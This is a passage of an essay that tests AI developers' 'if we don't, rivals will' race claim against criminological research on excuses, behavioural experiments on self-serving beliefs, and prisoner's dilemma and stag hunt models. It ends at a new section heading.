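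Some neutralization techniques are also very difficult to measure, an objection that the criminologist Robert Agnew raised in 1994, according to Ljubicic's *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt* (2018). A person who agrees on a questionnaire that it is fine to hit someone who insults you may be making an exception to a rule against violence, or may have no such rule. According to Kaptein and van Helvoort's *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (2019), Maruna and Copes added that many techniques overlap, which they thought might explain some of the inconsistent findings. Maruna and Copes also suspected that short survey questions miss excuses that people have built into the stories they tell about their lives.

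Maruna and Copes also rejected the common assumptions that all excuses and justifications are "bad" and that offenders can reform only by "accepting complete responsibility" for what they did. It doesn't follow that offenders' excuses are often true, because whether an excuse does harm is a different question from whether it is accurate. A thief can keep stealing because of an excuse that is true, and someone may get through a bad year with the help of a false one that hurts nobody.

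The leading AI companies had already released many models by the time Anthropic changed its policy in 2026. If the race claim is a neutralization, we would expect it mainly to help them continue, as Maruna and Copes proposed for offenders. But a developer with a good reason to continue would also repeat that reason with each new model, so repeating the race claim is consistent with both explanations.

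### Treating every excuse as a distortion

Therapists who treat sex offenders have been especially suspicious of excuses. They call many of their clients' explanations "cognitive distortions", beliefs that violate ordinary standards of rationality and help cause or maintain offending. *Is Denial an Obstacle to Effective Interventions with Perpetrators* (2023), a review on the website of Northern Ireland's probation service, reports an influential 1984 conclusion by Abel and colleagues. They held that child abusers' explanations were beliefs the abusers already had, which made the abuse seem legitimate to them, rather than mere excuses.

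Maruna and Mann (2006), in *A fundamental attribution error*, objected that the term lumps together attitudes that support offending, thinking during the offense, and excuses made afterward. Treatment programs often aim to eliminate the excuses, and officials give great weight to whether an offender "takes responsibility". Yet they wrote that the relationship between such excuses and future crime is "not at all clear". Their title refers to the familiar bias of explaining other people's behavior by their character and overlooking their circumstances. They also pointed out that, outside the criminal context, most people regard making excuses as normal and healthy.

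Maruna and Mann also made the uncontroversial point that behavior often has external causes. A man who says he offended because he had been drinking and had lost his job may be playing down his guilt, but he may also be right about what makes him dangerous. They therefore suggest treating excuses as clues to risk factors and distinguishing good accounts from bad excuses. They would rather help offenders take responsibility for the future than insist on responsibility for the past. Regulators could treat the race claim the same way. If developers carry on because they fear one another, their excuse points to a pressure that regulators could relieve, and regulators could fairly ask what the developers are doing to relieve it.

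Follow-up studies give some support to this more relaxed view of excuses. In *Denial and minimization among sexual offenders*, Langton, Barbaree and colleagues followed 436 sex offenders for more than five years on average. After controlling for psychopathic traits and treatment completion, they found that denying or minimizing the offense did not predict sexual reoffending in the group as a whole. Other research has linked denial to more reoffending among incest offenders and others at low risk, so excuses aren't always harmless. Banse et al. (2013) summarize an argument from Maruna's work that demanding a full admission may backfire, because offenders who take unconditional responsibility may come to see themselves as fundamentally bad people, which doesn't necessarily help them adjust. None of this shows whether excuses are accurate, because reoffending rates don't measure whether an offender's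 account of the original crime was true.

Auburn criticized the concept on different grounds in *Cognitive distortions as social practices*. He argued that a distortion is something people do when they talk, not something in their heads that causes crimes. He used recordings of a prison treatment group of eight offenders, concentrating on about 20 hours in which three of them took the "hot seat", where they had to describe their main offense and answer challenges from the group. One man described coming home with his family after a night out, before an episode of abuse. He started to say he had put on a record, then changed it to "some records", one of which included a tune called "The Stripper". Auburn notes that both versions would count as accurate, but the change makes it seem that the man came to that tune by chance rather than choosing it on purpose.

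So a statement can be accurate and still serve to reduce blame. The group's leaders had witness statements and other reports that could contradict an offender's story, but Auburn said he was not trying to determine which stories were accurate. He also could not tell from the recording whether this man was steering his listeners or had just remembered that there was more than one record. AI developers have similar choices of wording. A developer can say "our rivals are building it" or "we and our rivals are building it". Both are true, but the first makes the developer sound more like a bystander.

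### What the field studies can show

Minor (1981), the criminologist who proposed the defense of necessity, surveyed 478 students twice, asking which excuses they accepted and how often they had done things such as smoking marijuana, fighting, being drunk and disorderly, and having sex outside marriage. He expected the theory to apply mainly to conformists who had not yet broken the rule. Accepting an excuse was associated with later behavior, but the link was stronger among students who had already done the same thing. This fits the persistence account better than the view that excuses enable a first offense. It doesn't show that the excuses caused the repetition, since students who enjoyed marijuana might both accept excuses for smoking it and go on smoking it. *Rationalizing Delinquency*, a study of 626 young people in New Hampshire, criticizes earlier research for neglecting the possibility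 that behavior shapes attitudes.

Agnew's 1994 study gives the original theory more support. He used two waves of the National Youth Survey, a year apart, each with more than 1,600 respondents. The survey had begun with a national sample of Americans aged 11 to 17. Few respondents approved of violence in general, but a large percentage accepted justifications for it in particular situations, mostly when the victim had supposedly deserved it. The data suggested that accepting these justifications contributed to violence, especially among young people who disapproved of violence but had delinquent friends, a group close to the one Sykes and Matza had in mind.

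Agnew compared beliefs in one year with violence in the next, so his study gives some evidence about timing, although some respondents had presumably been in fights before they were first surveyed. It gives less evidence about sincerity, since respondents choose their answers. It gives none about accuracy, because the questions were about violence in general, and researchers had no particular fight about which to ask who had started it.

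Interviews with active criminals complicate the theory. In research published in 2005, Volkan Topalli interviewed drug dealers, street robbers and carjackers in St. Louis who lived by a "code of the streets". He argued that they did not need to neutralize guilt about their crimes. They needed excuses for good behavior, such as showing mercy to a victim, which could lose them respect. Jacobs and Copes later found partial support for Sykes and Matza among carjackers, who excused their bad conduct by explaining that it wasn't "really them", while remaining committed to crime.

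Another project on hardcore offenders shows how hard it is to establish sincerity. Topalli and his coauthors found that religious offenders used doctrines of forgiveness to calm their fear of death, and so felt freer to offend. The researchers attributed this to "purposeful distortion or genuine ignorance", which leaves open whether the offenders believed what they said. An outsider can at least compare an offender's version of a doctrine with what the religion teaches, but there is usually no such standard for an excuse about what happened during a crime.

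Dickinson and Jacques interviewed 33 drug sellers around St. Louis and 30 in suburban Atlanta, all of whom had sold drugs within the previous two years. Sellers of marijuana, LSD and mushrooms rarely expressed guilt, and one of them said, "I don't believe what I am doing is wrong." Sellers of crack, heroin and methamphetamine in the St. Louis group felt guilty about what the drugs could do to their customers. Even those who felt no guilt used neutralizations, and some resisted thinking of themselves as "drug dealers." These interviews are good evidence of how sellers talk once they are in the business, but they don't show what the same people thought before their first sale, and they rely on the sellers' own accounts of whether anyone was harmed.

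Maruna's *Making Good* (2001) has the same limit. It compares the life stories of people in Liverpool who had given up crime with those of people who were still committing it. Both groups blamed circumstances for much of their past. Those who had stopped stood out more for believing that they could control what happened next. So people can apparently keep their excuses and still change, but Maruna studied what the stories did for the people who told them and did not set out to check whether they were true.

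One researcher interviewed 30 convicted white-collar offenders, whose crimes included embezzlement, antitrust violations and tax offenses, and also used their case files and spoke to probation officers, prosecutors, judges and defense lawyers. Material like this could make it possible to check whether an embezzler really had the debts he complained of, or whether price-fixing really was the custom in an industry. But in the findings, the researcher classified the offenders' accounts as excuses or justifications, not as true or false.

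### The true believer

Researchers who classify excuses by their wording can easily lose the distinction between delinquents and people who, like Sykes and Matza's conscientious objectors, fully believe they are right. *I Did What I Believe Is Right* analyzed online comments by participants in operations that the hacker collective Anonymous carried out against American targets between 2008 and 2013. Roughly 62% of the 384 passages contained neutralizations. Yet a conscientious objector could have said the sentence in the title. If the hackers saw nothing wrong in their actions, then by Sykes and Matza's 1957 definition they had nothing to neutralize, even if their comments sounded like excuses. *When Being Bad is Good*, which extends the theory to convicted men's stories of right-wing violence, has the same problem. Comparing the race claim with a list of neutralization techniques has it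 too, because the comparison shows the form of the argument but not whether the developer needed an excuse.

Whether a developer who believes the race claim is a neutralizer depends partly on their other beliefs. One chief executive might think that advanced AI is safe and good and that building it needs no special defense. This person is like the objector, and the race claim is at most an extra argument to offer other people. Another might think that it would normally be wrong to build something that might kill everyone, but that rivals' determination to build it makes it permissible. This executive is just as sincere, but believes in an exception to a rule they accept. Sykes and Matza's theory still applies to them, because neutralizers also believe in their exceptions.

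The second executive accepts a rule and believes in an exception to it, but that doesn't make them a neutralizer. A soldier who kills in combat also accepts the rule against killing and believes in an exception to it. Sykes and Matza would not call him a neutralizer, because the law and most of society recognize his exception. Even if we knew everything the second executive believes and feels, we would still have to ask whether their exception is a good one.

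Guilt is not a reliable test of whether someone accepts a rule, because a successful neutralization removes the guilt. A developer who feels none may see no wrong in the work or may have found an effective excuse. The contrast between the two kinds of drug seller is still suggestive. Developers who say publicly that their technology could end in catastrophe are more like the heroin sellers than the marijuana sellers, because they believe their product may do terrible harm and have more to justify to themselves. David Krueger's testimony that company chiefs are desperate is consistent with this comparison. But people can also feel anguish over the right choice, as a doctor may after deciding which of two patients to treat.

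People who don't see themselves as doing the forbidden thing may never feel they need an excuse, which could be true of the sellers who avoided calling themselves drug dealers. Staff who regard their company as the responsible one in a reckless industry may not feel they need one either, and that might remain so even if they stopped believing the race claim.

Excuses can also turn into convictions. Criminologists have considered a process of hardening, in which people need an excuse the first few times they break a rule and later come to believe they need none. The leaders of an AI company might begin by telling themselves that they build dangerous systems only because of their rivals, and after several profitable years conclude that building them is simply good. Their new belief would be sincere, but also self-serving in that its benefits had shaped it.

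### Four combinations

An excuse's sincerity and accuracy can vary independently, which is easier to see if we keep the excuse the same. The table below uses two invented cases. In one, a shoplifter says the store's insurance will cover the loss. In the other, the managers of a factory that dumps waste into a river say their competitors dump too.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | *Crime:* The shoplifter used to work at the store and knows that its insurance covers theft. It still does. *Business:* The managers have seen their competitors dumping, and the dumping continues. | *Crime:* The shoplifter assumes that every store has such insurance. This one doesn't. *Business:* The managers rely on an old report. Their competitors have since installed treatment plants. |
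| **Insincere** | *Crime:* The shoplifter thinks the store is uninsured and makes up the claim to calm a friend. The store does have insurance. *Business:* The managers think they are the only ones dumping and invent the claim for an inspector. Their competitors are secretly doing it as well. | *Crime:* The shoplifter knows that the store is uninsured and lies about it. *Business:* The managers know that their competitors have stopped and say that they haven't. |

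Insincere but accurate excuses matter for arguments about hypocrisy, though they may look contrived. An inspector who finds a memo proving that the managers invented their claim still has to test the water downstream of the other factories, because the memo contains no information about what they discharge. If the managers had instead made an honest mistake by relying on an old report, questioning them would only confirm that they believe what they say.

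A developer could be in any of these four positions, and different developers may be in different ones. Developers are harder to place, though, because no inspector can check what rivals would do if one developer stopped.

Many real excuses are also only partly true. *excuses excuses* (2012), a post from the British charity the RSA, observes that the excuses institutions make for themselves usually contain enough truth for the people using them to believe them. One example is the British members of Parliament who fiddled their expenses and told themselves that they were underpaid. "Our competitors do it too" is often a half-truth. If three of the factory's five competitors are dumping, the managers can say this with a clear conscience and leave their listeners with the impression that all five are. The race claim has the same weakness. When a developer says that "others" will build it anyway,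 some rivals might carry on regardless while others would be glad to stop.

### When a true excuse falls short

A shoplifter who says, sincerely and correctly, that the store is insured has still stolen something. Insurance only shifts the loss to the insurer and eventually to other customers. Likewise, a factory's waste is no cleaner because other factories pollute too. Both speakers have stated a fact correctly, but they still need a further premise to conclude that the act was all right.

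How much more the speaker has to show depends on whether the fact supports an excuse or a justification. The philosopher Marcia Baron, in a paper also called *Excuses, Excuses*, writes that both clear a person of blame, but in different ways, and that it has proved difficult to agree on what the difference is. On the everyday version of the distinction, the factory's managers might say that competitors who dump would have driven them out of business if they had paid for treatment. That could be a decent excuse, since we might blame them less than we would blame a monopolist who polluted to save a little money. But it doesn't show that they were right to pollute. To justify the dumping, they would need a stronger claim, perhaps that the river would have been just as dirty without them and that closing the plant would have done more harm.

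Developers use the same fact about their rivals both to excuse and to justify what they do. A developer who says the race leaves it no choice is asking us to blame it less, while one who says the world is safer if it stays in the race is asking us to agree with what it is doing. We can fully accept the first claim without accepting the second. For example, a regulator could sympathize with a company that felt it had no choice, believe its whole account, and still forbid it to go ahead.

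## Experiments that separate an excuse from a reason

Interviews with offenders can't easily show whether people acted for the reasons they give or found those reasons afterward. Experimenters can get around this by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving both the same reason for doing something selfish, but letting only one group gain much from it. If the reason alone influences people, both groups should believe and do the same things. If the people who stand to gain believe the reason more readily, or give it more weight, then self-interest is probably influencing them.

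Nobody can randomly choose which AI companies profit from a race. Economists have instead studied the effect of self-interest in games where people, usually students, divide small sums of money.

### Declining to find out

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave them $5. Most chose the even split. In a second version, participants again chose between $6 and $5 but didn't know how either choice would affect the other person. Taking the $6 might leave that person $1, as before, or $5, in which case it would be better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button.

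Many people preferred not to click the button. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the original experiment, 27% of people took the $6 when they knew it would cost the other person $4. In the second version, 63% took it when the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first. Anyone who cared about a fair result could have clicked the button and chosen it, so the extra selfish choices came from people who could have learned the payoffs but didn't want to.

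The original comparison had only 19 people in one group and 16 in the other, but the finding has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which hid each person's choices even from the experimenters. This suggests that the students weren't just trying to look good to them. Ahumada and colleagues repeated the experiment in Pittsburgh with 213 undergraduates, using a children's hospital as the recipient. The share who chose selfishly rose from 17% with full information to 55% without it.

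Participants in these experiments did not have to lie or adopt a false belief. Similarly, an AI developer that avoided asking its rivals whether they would accept a pause could truthfully say that it knew of none that would.

### The same risk, weighed twice

People who don't want to donate to a charity often say that the money might do no good. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested whether this risk really puts them off. She recruited 100 Stanford undergraduates and worked out how large a donation to the American Red Cross each of them valued as much as $10 for themselves. The average was $17.30, excluding 42 students who wouldn't give up the $10 even for a $30 donation and one whose answers were inconsistent. She then made the donation uncertain, for example by giving the charity only a 95% chance of getting the money.

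Exley measured how much students valued this risky donation in two ways. When they compared it with a smaller but certain donation, they couldn't keep any money either way, and the 5% risk lowered the value they put on it by 8%. When they compared it with certain cash for themselves, the same risk lowered its value by 32%. A donation they had valued at $10 of their own money was now worth about $6.80 to them, though the charity would still get the full amount 19 times out of 20.

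Risk to their own winnings had the opposite effect. Students valued a gamble for themselves more when the alternative was a certain donation than when it was certain cash for themselves. Exley repeated the study with 44 students deciding about money for another student instead of a charity, and again found strong evidence that they used risk as an excuse. In Pittsburgh, the effect of risk to the charity was less than half as large, and Ahumada and colleagues couldn't confirm the effect of risk to the students' own winnings.

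Exley told the students the exact odds, so they couldn't deceive themselves about them, but the weight they gave those odds changed. This bias is subtler than a false belief because the reason the person gives is accurate. Suppose a developer correctly estimates that a rival has a 20% chance of joining a pause, and dismisses this as too small to act on. If it also spends heavily on research projects with a 20% chance of success, then long odds alone can't explain its refusal. It might still have a good reason for treating the two cases differently, such as a larger loss if the pause fails.

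### Thinking worse of the other player

The race claim depends on a prediction about somebody else's behavior, and no experimenter can tell the developer the odds. The closest laboratory equivalent is a "corruption game" that Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues devised for *Conveniently Upset* (2015). In their preferred version, two players start with 10 tokens each. One, the allocator, can move tokens between the two accounts. At the same time, the other, the seller, chooses the price the experimenter will pay for all the tokens. He can choose 1.50 Argentine pesos each, or 0.50 pesos each and a private payment of 5 pesos to himself. An allocator who thinks the seller has taken the payment at her expense may feel entitled to some of his tokens.

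Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two. The sellers didn't know which kind of allocator they had, so both kinds should have made the same predictions about them. But 85% of the allocators who could take eight tokens thought their seller had taken the payment, compared with 48% of those who could take two. The difference appeared even though both groups could win a prize for guessing correctly. Di Tella and colleagues concluded that people avoid generosity by distorting their beliefs about how generous others are.

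The allocator who expects the worst of the seller resembles a developer who says its rivals won't stop. Each would benefit from an act that would otherwise look wrong, and each defends it by predicting that someone else will behave badly. But the allocator thinks the seller deserves less, while the developer thinks holding back would be useless.

### Which group was wrong

The two groups of allocators disagreed, so at least one of them was mistaken on average. The group with more to gain seems more likely to have been wrong. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019) checked this in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* by comparing the allocators' predictions with what the sellers had done. They also ran the game themselves in Zurich with 106 pairs of players, and asked 55 outsiders who had nothing to gain from thinking badly of the sellers to make the same predictions.

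| Experiment | Prediction by allocators who could take two tokens | Prediction by allocators who could take eight | Prediction by neutral observers | Sellers who really took the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, first version | 49% | 69% | not asked | 75% |
| Argentina, preferred version | 48% | 64% | not asked | 66% |
| Zurich | 33% | 47% | 46% | 42% |

In all three experiments, the allocators with more to gain had more accurate beliefs about the sellers, while the others were too trusting. Di Tella and colleagues were right that the opportunity to take more made people more cynical, but the cynical allocators' beliefs were not, on average, unfair to the sellers.

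Ging-Jehli and colleagues had found something similar in a different game that looks even more like a race. Ann and Bob each have 10 chips. Ann first decides how many to take from Bob, and Bob then uses what he has left to take chips from Ann. Ann can protect herself completely by taking everything he has, and 50 of the 80 people in her role did. On average, those 50 predicted that Bob would take 8.16 chips if Ann took nothing, while the other 30 predicted 4.2. The higher predictions could be self-serving cynicism, but people who truly expect an attack will also take more. The average prediction across everyone in Ann's role was 6.7 chips. Neutral observers predicted 6.3 and the Bobs took 5.6, and neither figure was statistically significantly different from 6.7.

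They proposed a simple model of why low-gain allocators might be too trusting. Let *x* be the share of the money Ann keeps, *p* the true probability that Bob is an undeserving type, and *q* her belief about that probability. Ann puts a weight of d_L on the welfare of an undeserving Bob and a larger weight, d_H, on that of a deserving one. She chooses *x* and *q* to maximize

v(x) + [q·d_L + (1 − q)·d_H]·v(1 − x) + P − C,

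where v is the value of money, P is the prize for accuracy and C is the mental cost of deceiving herself. As *q* moves away from *p*, P shrinks and C grows. A higher *q* makes the term in brackets smaller, so Ann never gains by thinking Bob worse than he is. She does gain by thinking him better, because she enjoys giving to someone who deserves it. This benefit is proportional to (d_H − d_L)·v(1 − x), so it shrinks as she keeps more. An Ann who can take most of the money therefore has less reason to flatter Bob, and her belief moves toward the truth. A neutral observer has only P and C to consider and simply reports *p*.

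This model assumes that Ann feels no guilt about taking money from a good person. If she did, she could gain from exaggerating Bob's faults. Whether the model predicts that people with a stake become unfair to others or merely stop flattering them therefore depends on the motives we assume they have. Ging-Jehli and colleagues acknowledge that other models might give other predictions. Their results still suggest that if developers expect less restraint from their rivals in the AI race than some other group does, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is biased.

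### How well the results hold up

Three groups have repeated the corruption game. Ging-Jehli and colleagues confirmed the gap between the two kinds of allocators. Ahumada and colleagues found a smaller gap in allocators' beliefs about their own seller, and almost none in their beliefs about sellers in general. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, used a somewhat different design and a larger sample than the original and didn't find the effect; if anything, the bias went the other way. He concluded that self-serving beliefs about others in such games are "quite sensitive and hard to capture". FORRT's *Conveniently Upset*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records only Verrina's failed replication, so a reader who relied on it would think worse of the original than the full record warrants.

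The Pittsburgh replications allow a comparison across the three kinds of excuse.

| What the researchers measured | Original effect | Effect in Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in selfish choices when people could avoid information | 36 percentage points | 38 points |
| Fall in the value of a risky donation when the giver's own money was at stake | 9.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Rise in allocators who thought their own seller had taken the payment | 32.5 points | 22.5 points |
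| Rise in allocators' estimates of how many sellers had done so | 15.1 points | 3 points |

The excuse that most resembles the race claim is the least secure of the three. The corruption game may even measure something other than self-interest. A seller who keeps all his tokens earns 15 pesos by staying honest and 10 by taking the payment, so taking it is worthwhile only if he expects to end up with fewer than five tokens. An allocator who can take eight may forget that the seller doesn't know this, and so expect him to protect himself. Ging-Jehli and colleagues point out that this mistake, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge, could also produce the gap. In Pittsburgh, the instructions stressed that sellers didn't know, and Ahumada and colleagues think this may be one reason they found less distortion. Developers could make the same mistake in good faith, by assuming that their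 rivals see the contest as they do.

A newer experiment suggests that people are more prone to self-serving beliefs when the facts are unclear, as they are about how rivals would react to a pause. Ahumada (2025) had people earn money at a task in which both effort and luck could matter, then let them redistribute it. When the roles of effort and luck were more uncertain, participants were more likely to attribute their partner's success to luck, and those who used this excuse were less willing to share.

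### "If I don't, someone else will"

Fewer experiments deal with the excuse that one's own choice made no difference. In the best known, a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, participants could accept money in return for the death of a laboratory mouse. More did so when they bargained in a market than when they decided alone. Exley lists it with experiments in which people "rely on the possibility that their decisions did not influence the outcome".

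Economists have disputed how to interpret this result. The traders bargained over several rounds, while the people who decided alone chose once. Repetition might have reduced the traders' reluctance, even if none of them thought the mouse would die anyway.

Dana and colleagues also tested a kind of shared responsibility. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about their paper, explains the set-up with three people. Alice and Bob each choose between the $6 and $5 options, and Cindy gets $1 if both choose the selfish $6 option and $5 otherwise. Alice and Bob are each much more likely to choose selfishly in this set-up than when either decides alone.

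This experiment reverses the logic of the race claim. If Bob chooses selfishly, Alice can still protect Cindy by being fair, so his selfishness makes her choice decisive. In the race claim, Cindy loses if *either* of them is selfish, so Alice's fairness is useless whenever Bob behaves badly. Sharing the blame apparently reassured people in Alice's position, even though each could have prevented the harm. AI companies may face a mixture of the two situations. A danger that any single company could cause fits the race claim, but a danger that arises only because several companies are rushing is closer to the experiment.

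In a 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir studied the replacement excuse by testing whether people behave more selfishly when somebody else will take the selfish option if they don't. According to Ging-Jehli and colleagues, Bartling and Özdemir found that people don't use the excuse where a strong social norm applies. Where no norm condemned the selfish act, people were more inclined to take it if another person could do so instead. This suggests that the excuse appeals most when it is unclear whether the act is wrong, as it is with building advanced AI. If so, a clear public rule might reduce the excuse's appeal, even if rivals would go ahead.

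This design has a weakness as a test for excuses, because the presence of a second person really does change what happens if the first abstains, whereas a larger opportunity to take tokens in the corruption game gave allocators no new information about the seller. Someone who behaves more selfishly in a replacement experiment may be looking for an excuse, or may have noticed that abstaining won't help anyone. An experimenter could separate the two by asking people with nothing to gain whether the act is acceptable, and comparing their answers with those of the people who would profit.

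People also don't use every excuse they are given. *Resisting moral wiggle room* (2014) tested games in which one player treats another well or badly and the other then responds. Giving the second player an excuse for not returning a kindness had no effect, though the same type of excuse strongly reduces giving in the simple division game. Relations between AI companies are probably closer to these games than to charity. The result therefore gives some reason to hope that if one company made a conciliatory move that hurt its own position, its rivals would not use the first available excuse to ignore it.

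### What a group difference says about one person

Suppose an allocator in the original corruption game could take eight tokens and says that her seller is corrupt. Her group was more likely to say this because they had more to gain, but 48% of the allocators with little to gain said it too. If the larger opportunity never made anyone more trusting, then of every 85 accusers in her group, about 48 would have made the accusation anyway and about 37 made it because of the money. So the chance that self-interest produced her belief is about 44%, and we can't tell from her statement which kind of accuser she is.

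Her accusation may also be true. Two thirds of the sellers in that experiment took the payment, and the allocators knew nothing about their own seller, so about two thirds of the accusations would have been right. Anyone who wanted the prize should have guessed "corrupt", so people's interests pushed them toward the better guess. In Zurich only 42% of sellers took the payment, so the better guess was "honest". There, 49% of the high-gain allocators made the accusation, compared with 19% of the others, and most of the accusations would have been wrong. The same kind of bias was present in both places, so finding it doesn't show which accusations were true.

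Studies disagree about whether some people are habitual excuse-makers. Exley thought some were, because students who used risk as an excuse were also more likely to avoid information in a version of the game by Dana and colleagues. Ahumada and colleagues found no such link in their own data, and when they reanalyzed Exley's data with a simpler method, the correlation between using one excuse and using the other was about −0.02. People who were plainly selfish in one game did tend to be selfish in the other. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that people may be able to use only so many excuses in a short time in front of the same observer. Whatever the explanation, catching a chief executive in one convenient excuse would be poor evidence that the race claim is another.

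### From students to companies

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. It isn't clear whether larger stakes would strengthen or weaken the bias, since a company has far more than an allocator to gain from a convenient belief and to lose from a wrong one. In a test of modestly higher stakes, Ging-Jehli and colleagues replaced each Argentine peso with 1.20 Swiss francs, which multiplied the real payoffs by about nine. The gap between the groups persisted, at 30 percentage points compared with 37 in the original, but the prize for a correct guess was still only six francs.

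Companies also form beliefs differently from the students, who guessed alone, within a few minutes, about strangers. An AI company can study its rivals for years, hire away their staff and pay analysts to look for mistakes in its forecasts, which should leave less room for wishful thinking. But its employees talk mostly to one another, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* observes that people find it much easier to maintain biased beliefs when all their peers share them. Exley also cites experiments in which people reach more selfish results by delegating the decision to someone else, which companies often do.

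The published experiments may make the evidence look more reliable than it is. Bartoš, in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 test results from 99 articles in a neighboring field and found signs that many unfavorable studies were missing and that few of the published results would replicate. Research on excuses is a different field, but the Pittsburgh results, where two of the three effects shrank, are a reason for similar caution. I would therefore use the experiments as evidence that self-interest can bias beliefs about a rival, but not to estimate how much it biases the beliefs of any AI company.

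The largest obstacle is that we have no record of actual behavior to check beliefs against, like the sellers' recorded choices. We could ask an AI company how it would respond to a pause, but Sternal points out in *Interpreting cynical beliefs about others* that people tend to overstate their own good behavior. Researchers who treat such reports as the truth can mistake a realistic observer for a cynic. A developer that doubts a rival's promise to stop might likewise look cynical but be right.

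## What must be true for a competitive-pressure argument to succeed

A developer with a motive to expect the worst of its rivals may still be right about them. We can find out with a premise test, which checks whether a premise of the argument is true, regardless of who asserts it. The test requires a full list of premises, which people who appeal to competitive pressure seldom give.

Elon Musk's explanation of why he started an AI company is typical. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him saying in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realized "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he could then be a spectator or a participant, and he preferred to participate. His explanation combines a factual claim with a preference. We could accept the claim and still think that he should have remained a spectator, or that he had other choices.

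### The six premises

A complete version of the argument needs at least these premises:

1. A rival exists and is close to building the dangerous thing itself.
2. The rival would proceed if this actor stopped.
3. Stopping would neither slow the rival nor change how careful it is.
4. The outcome is better with this actor in the race than without it.
5. No workable agreement to stop or slow down is available.
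6. If all of this is true, taking part is permissible.

Only the last is purely a moral claim, although "better" also depends on what we value. The table lists evidence relevant to the others.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is close | Independent tests place its systems just behind the leader's, and it has the chips and staff to continue | It is years behind, or lacks some essential resource |
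| It would proceed | It kept going when others slowed down, or it has customers and state backing that don't depend on the competition | It has slowed when others did, or its budget follows its competitors' budgets |
| Stopping would not affect its speed or care | It does its own research, and its testing didn't change when competition increased | It builds on the actor's research, or it shortened its tests to answer the actor's launches |
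| The outcome is better with this actor | Outsiders find the actor's systems safer, and it has a real chance of leading | Its safety record is no better, or it mostly takes staff and money from other careful companies |
| No agreement is available | Rivals have refused serious offers, or nobody could detect cheating | Nobody has made an offer, or inspectors could check compliance |

The factual premises can each be plausible even if they are unlikely to all be true. If all five were 80% likely and independent, the chance that all were true would be only about 33%. In practice they are connected, and the same fact can support one and weaken another. Suppose a rival stays close by stealing the leader's model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider this a serious possibility because companies would find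 it very hard to keep out well-resourced spies. The theft would show that the rival is close, but it would also suggest that the rival would slow down if the leader stopped, because there would be nothing new to steal.

People who claim that a rival would proceed anyway also tend to assume, often without saying so, that nothing we do can influence the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race no matter what, but they think no such opponent exists. Racing gives an opponent a reason to fear domination and may convince it that mutual restraint is hopeless. A country that holds back can still use threats or offers of cooperation. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, made a similar point about American companies' warnings against China. Chinese leaders can hear those warnings too, and if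 they believe that whoever falls behind will lose permanently, they have a reason to speed up, which would then seem to confirm the warnings.

### Two games that look alike

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, seems to describe an AI race well. In the table below, each player can restrain itself or advance. Each cell gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

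| Prisoner's dilemma | Other restrains | Other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You advance** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Advancing is better for you whatever the other player does. If it restrains itself, you get 4 by advancing and 3 by restraining yourself. If it advances, you get 1 by advancing and 0 by restraining yourself. The other player is in the same position, so you both advance and get 1 each, though you would each have gotten 3 if you had both restrained yourselves.

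The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but safer prize.

| Stag hunt | Other restrains | Other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You advance** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here restraint is better if you expect the other player to restrain itself, since 4 is more than 3, and advancing is better only if you expect it to advance. Let *p* be the probability that the other player restrains itself. Restraint then gives you 4*p* on average, and advancing gives you 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint gives you 3*p* and advancing gives you 1 + 3*p*, so advancing is better by exactly one point whatever you expect.

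Which game the developers are in affects how hard it is to reach an agreement. In a stag hunt, assurance is enough, because neither player has a reason to advance if each can see that the other is holding back. A prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty, because a player who knows the other will hold back still does better by advancing. With these numbers, any fine of more than one point for advancing would make restraint the better choice for both. A developer that says no agreement could work therefore has to show that nobody could provide assurance, if it is in a stag hunt, or that nobody could enforce a penalty, if it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

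The game that fits depends partly on how we describe the choice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Both descriptions could apply to the same company at the same time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that believers in a race have the payoffs wrong. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Mutual restraint is also worth 3, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still weakly dominant. In their revised table, a country that races does equally well if its opponent holds back and gets 1 instead of 0 if its opponent races, so any doubt about the opponent still favors racing. The game would be a stag hunt only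 if racing alone were worse than mutual restraint, as it might be if it carried a serious risk of disaster.

These tables contain only the players' own payoffs, so we can't use them to determine what is permissible. They leave out people who would die in a catastrophe but don't run an AI company.

### A model of cutting corners

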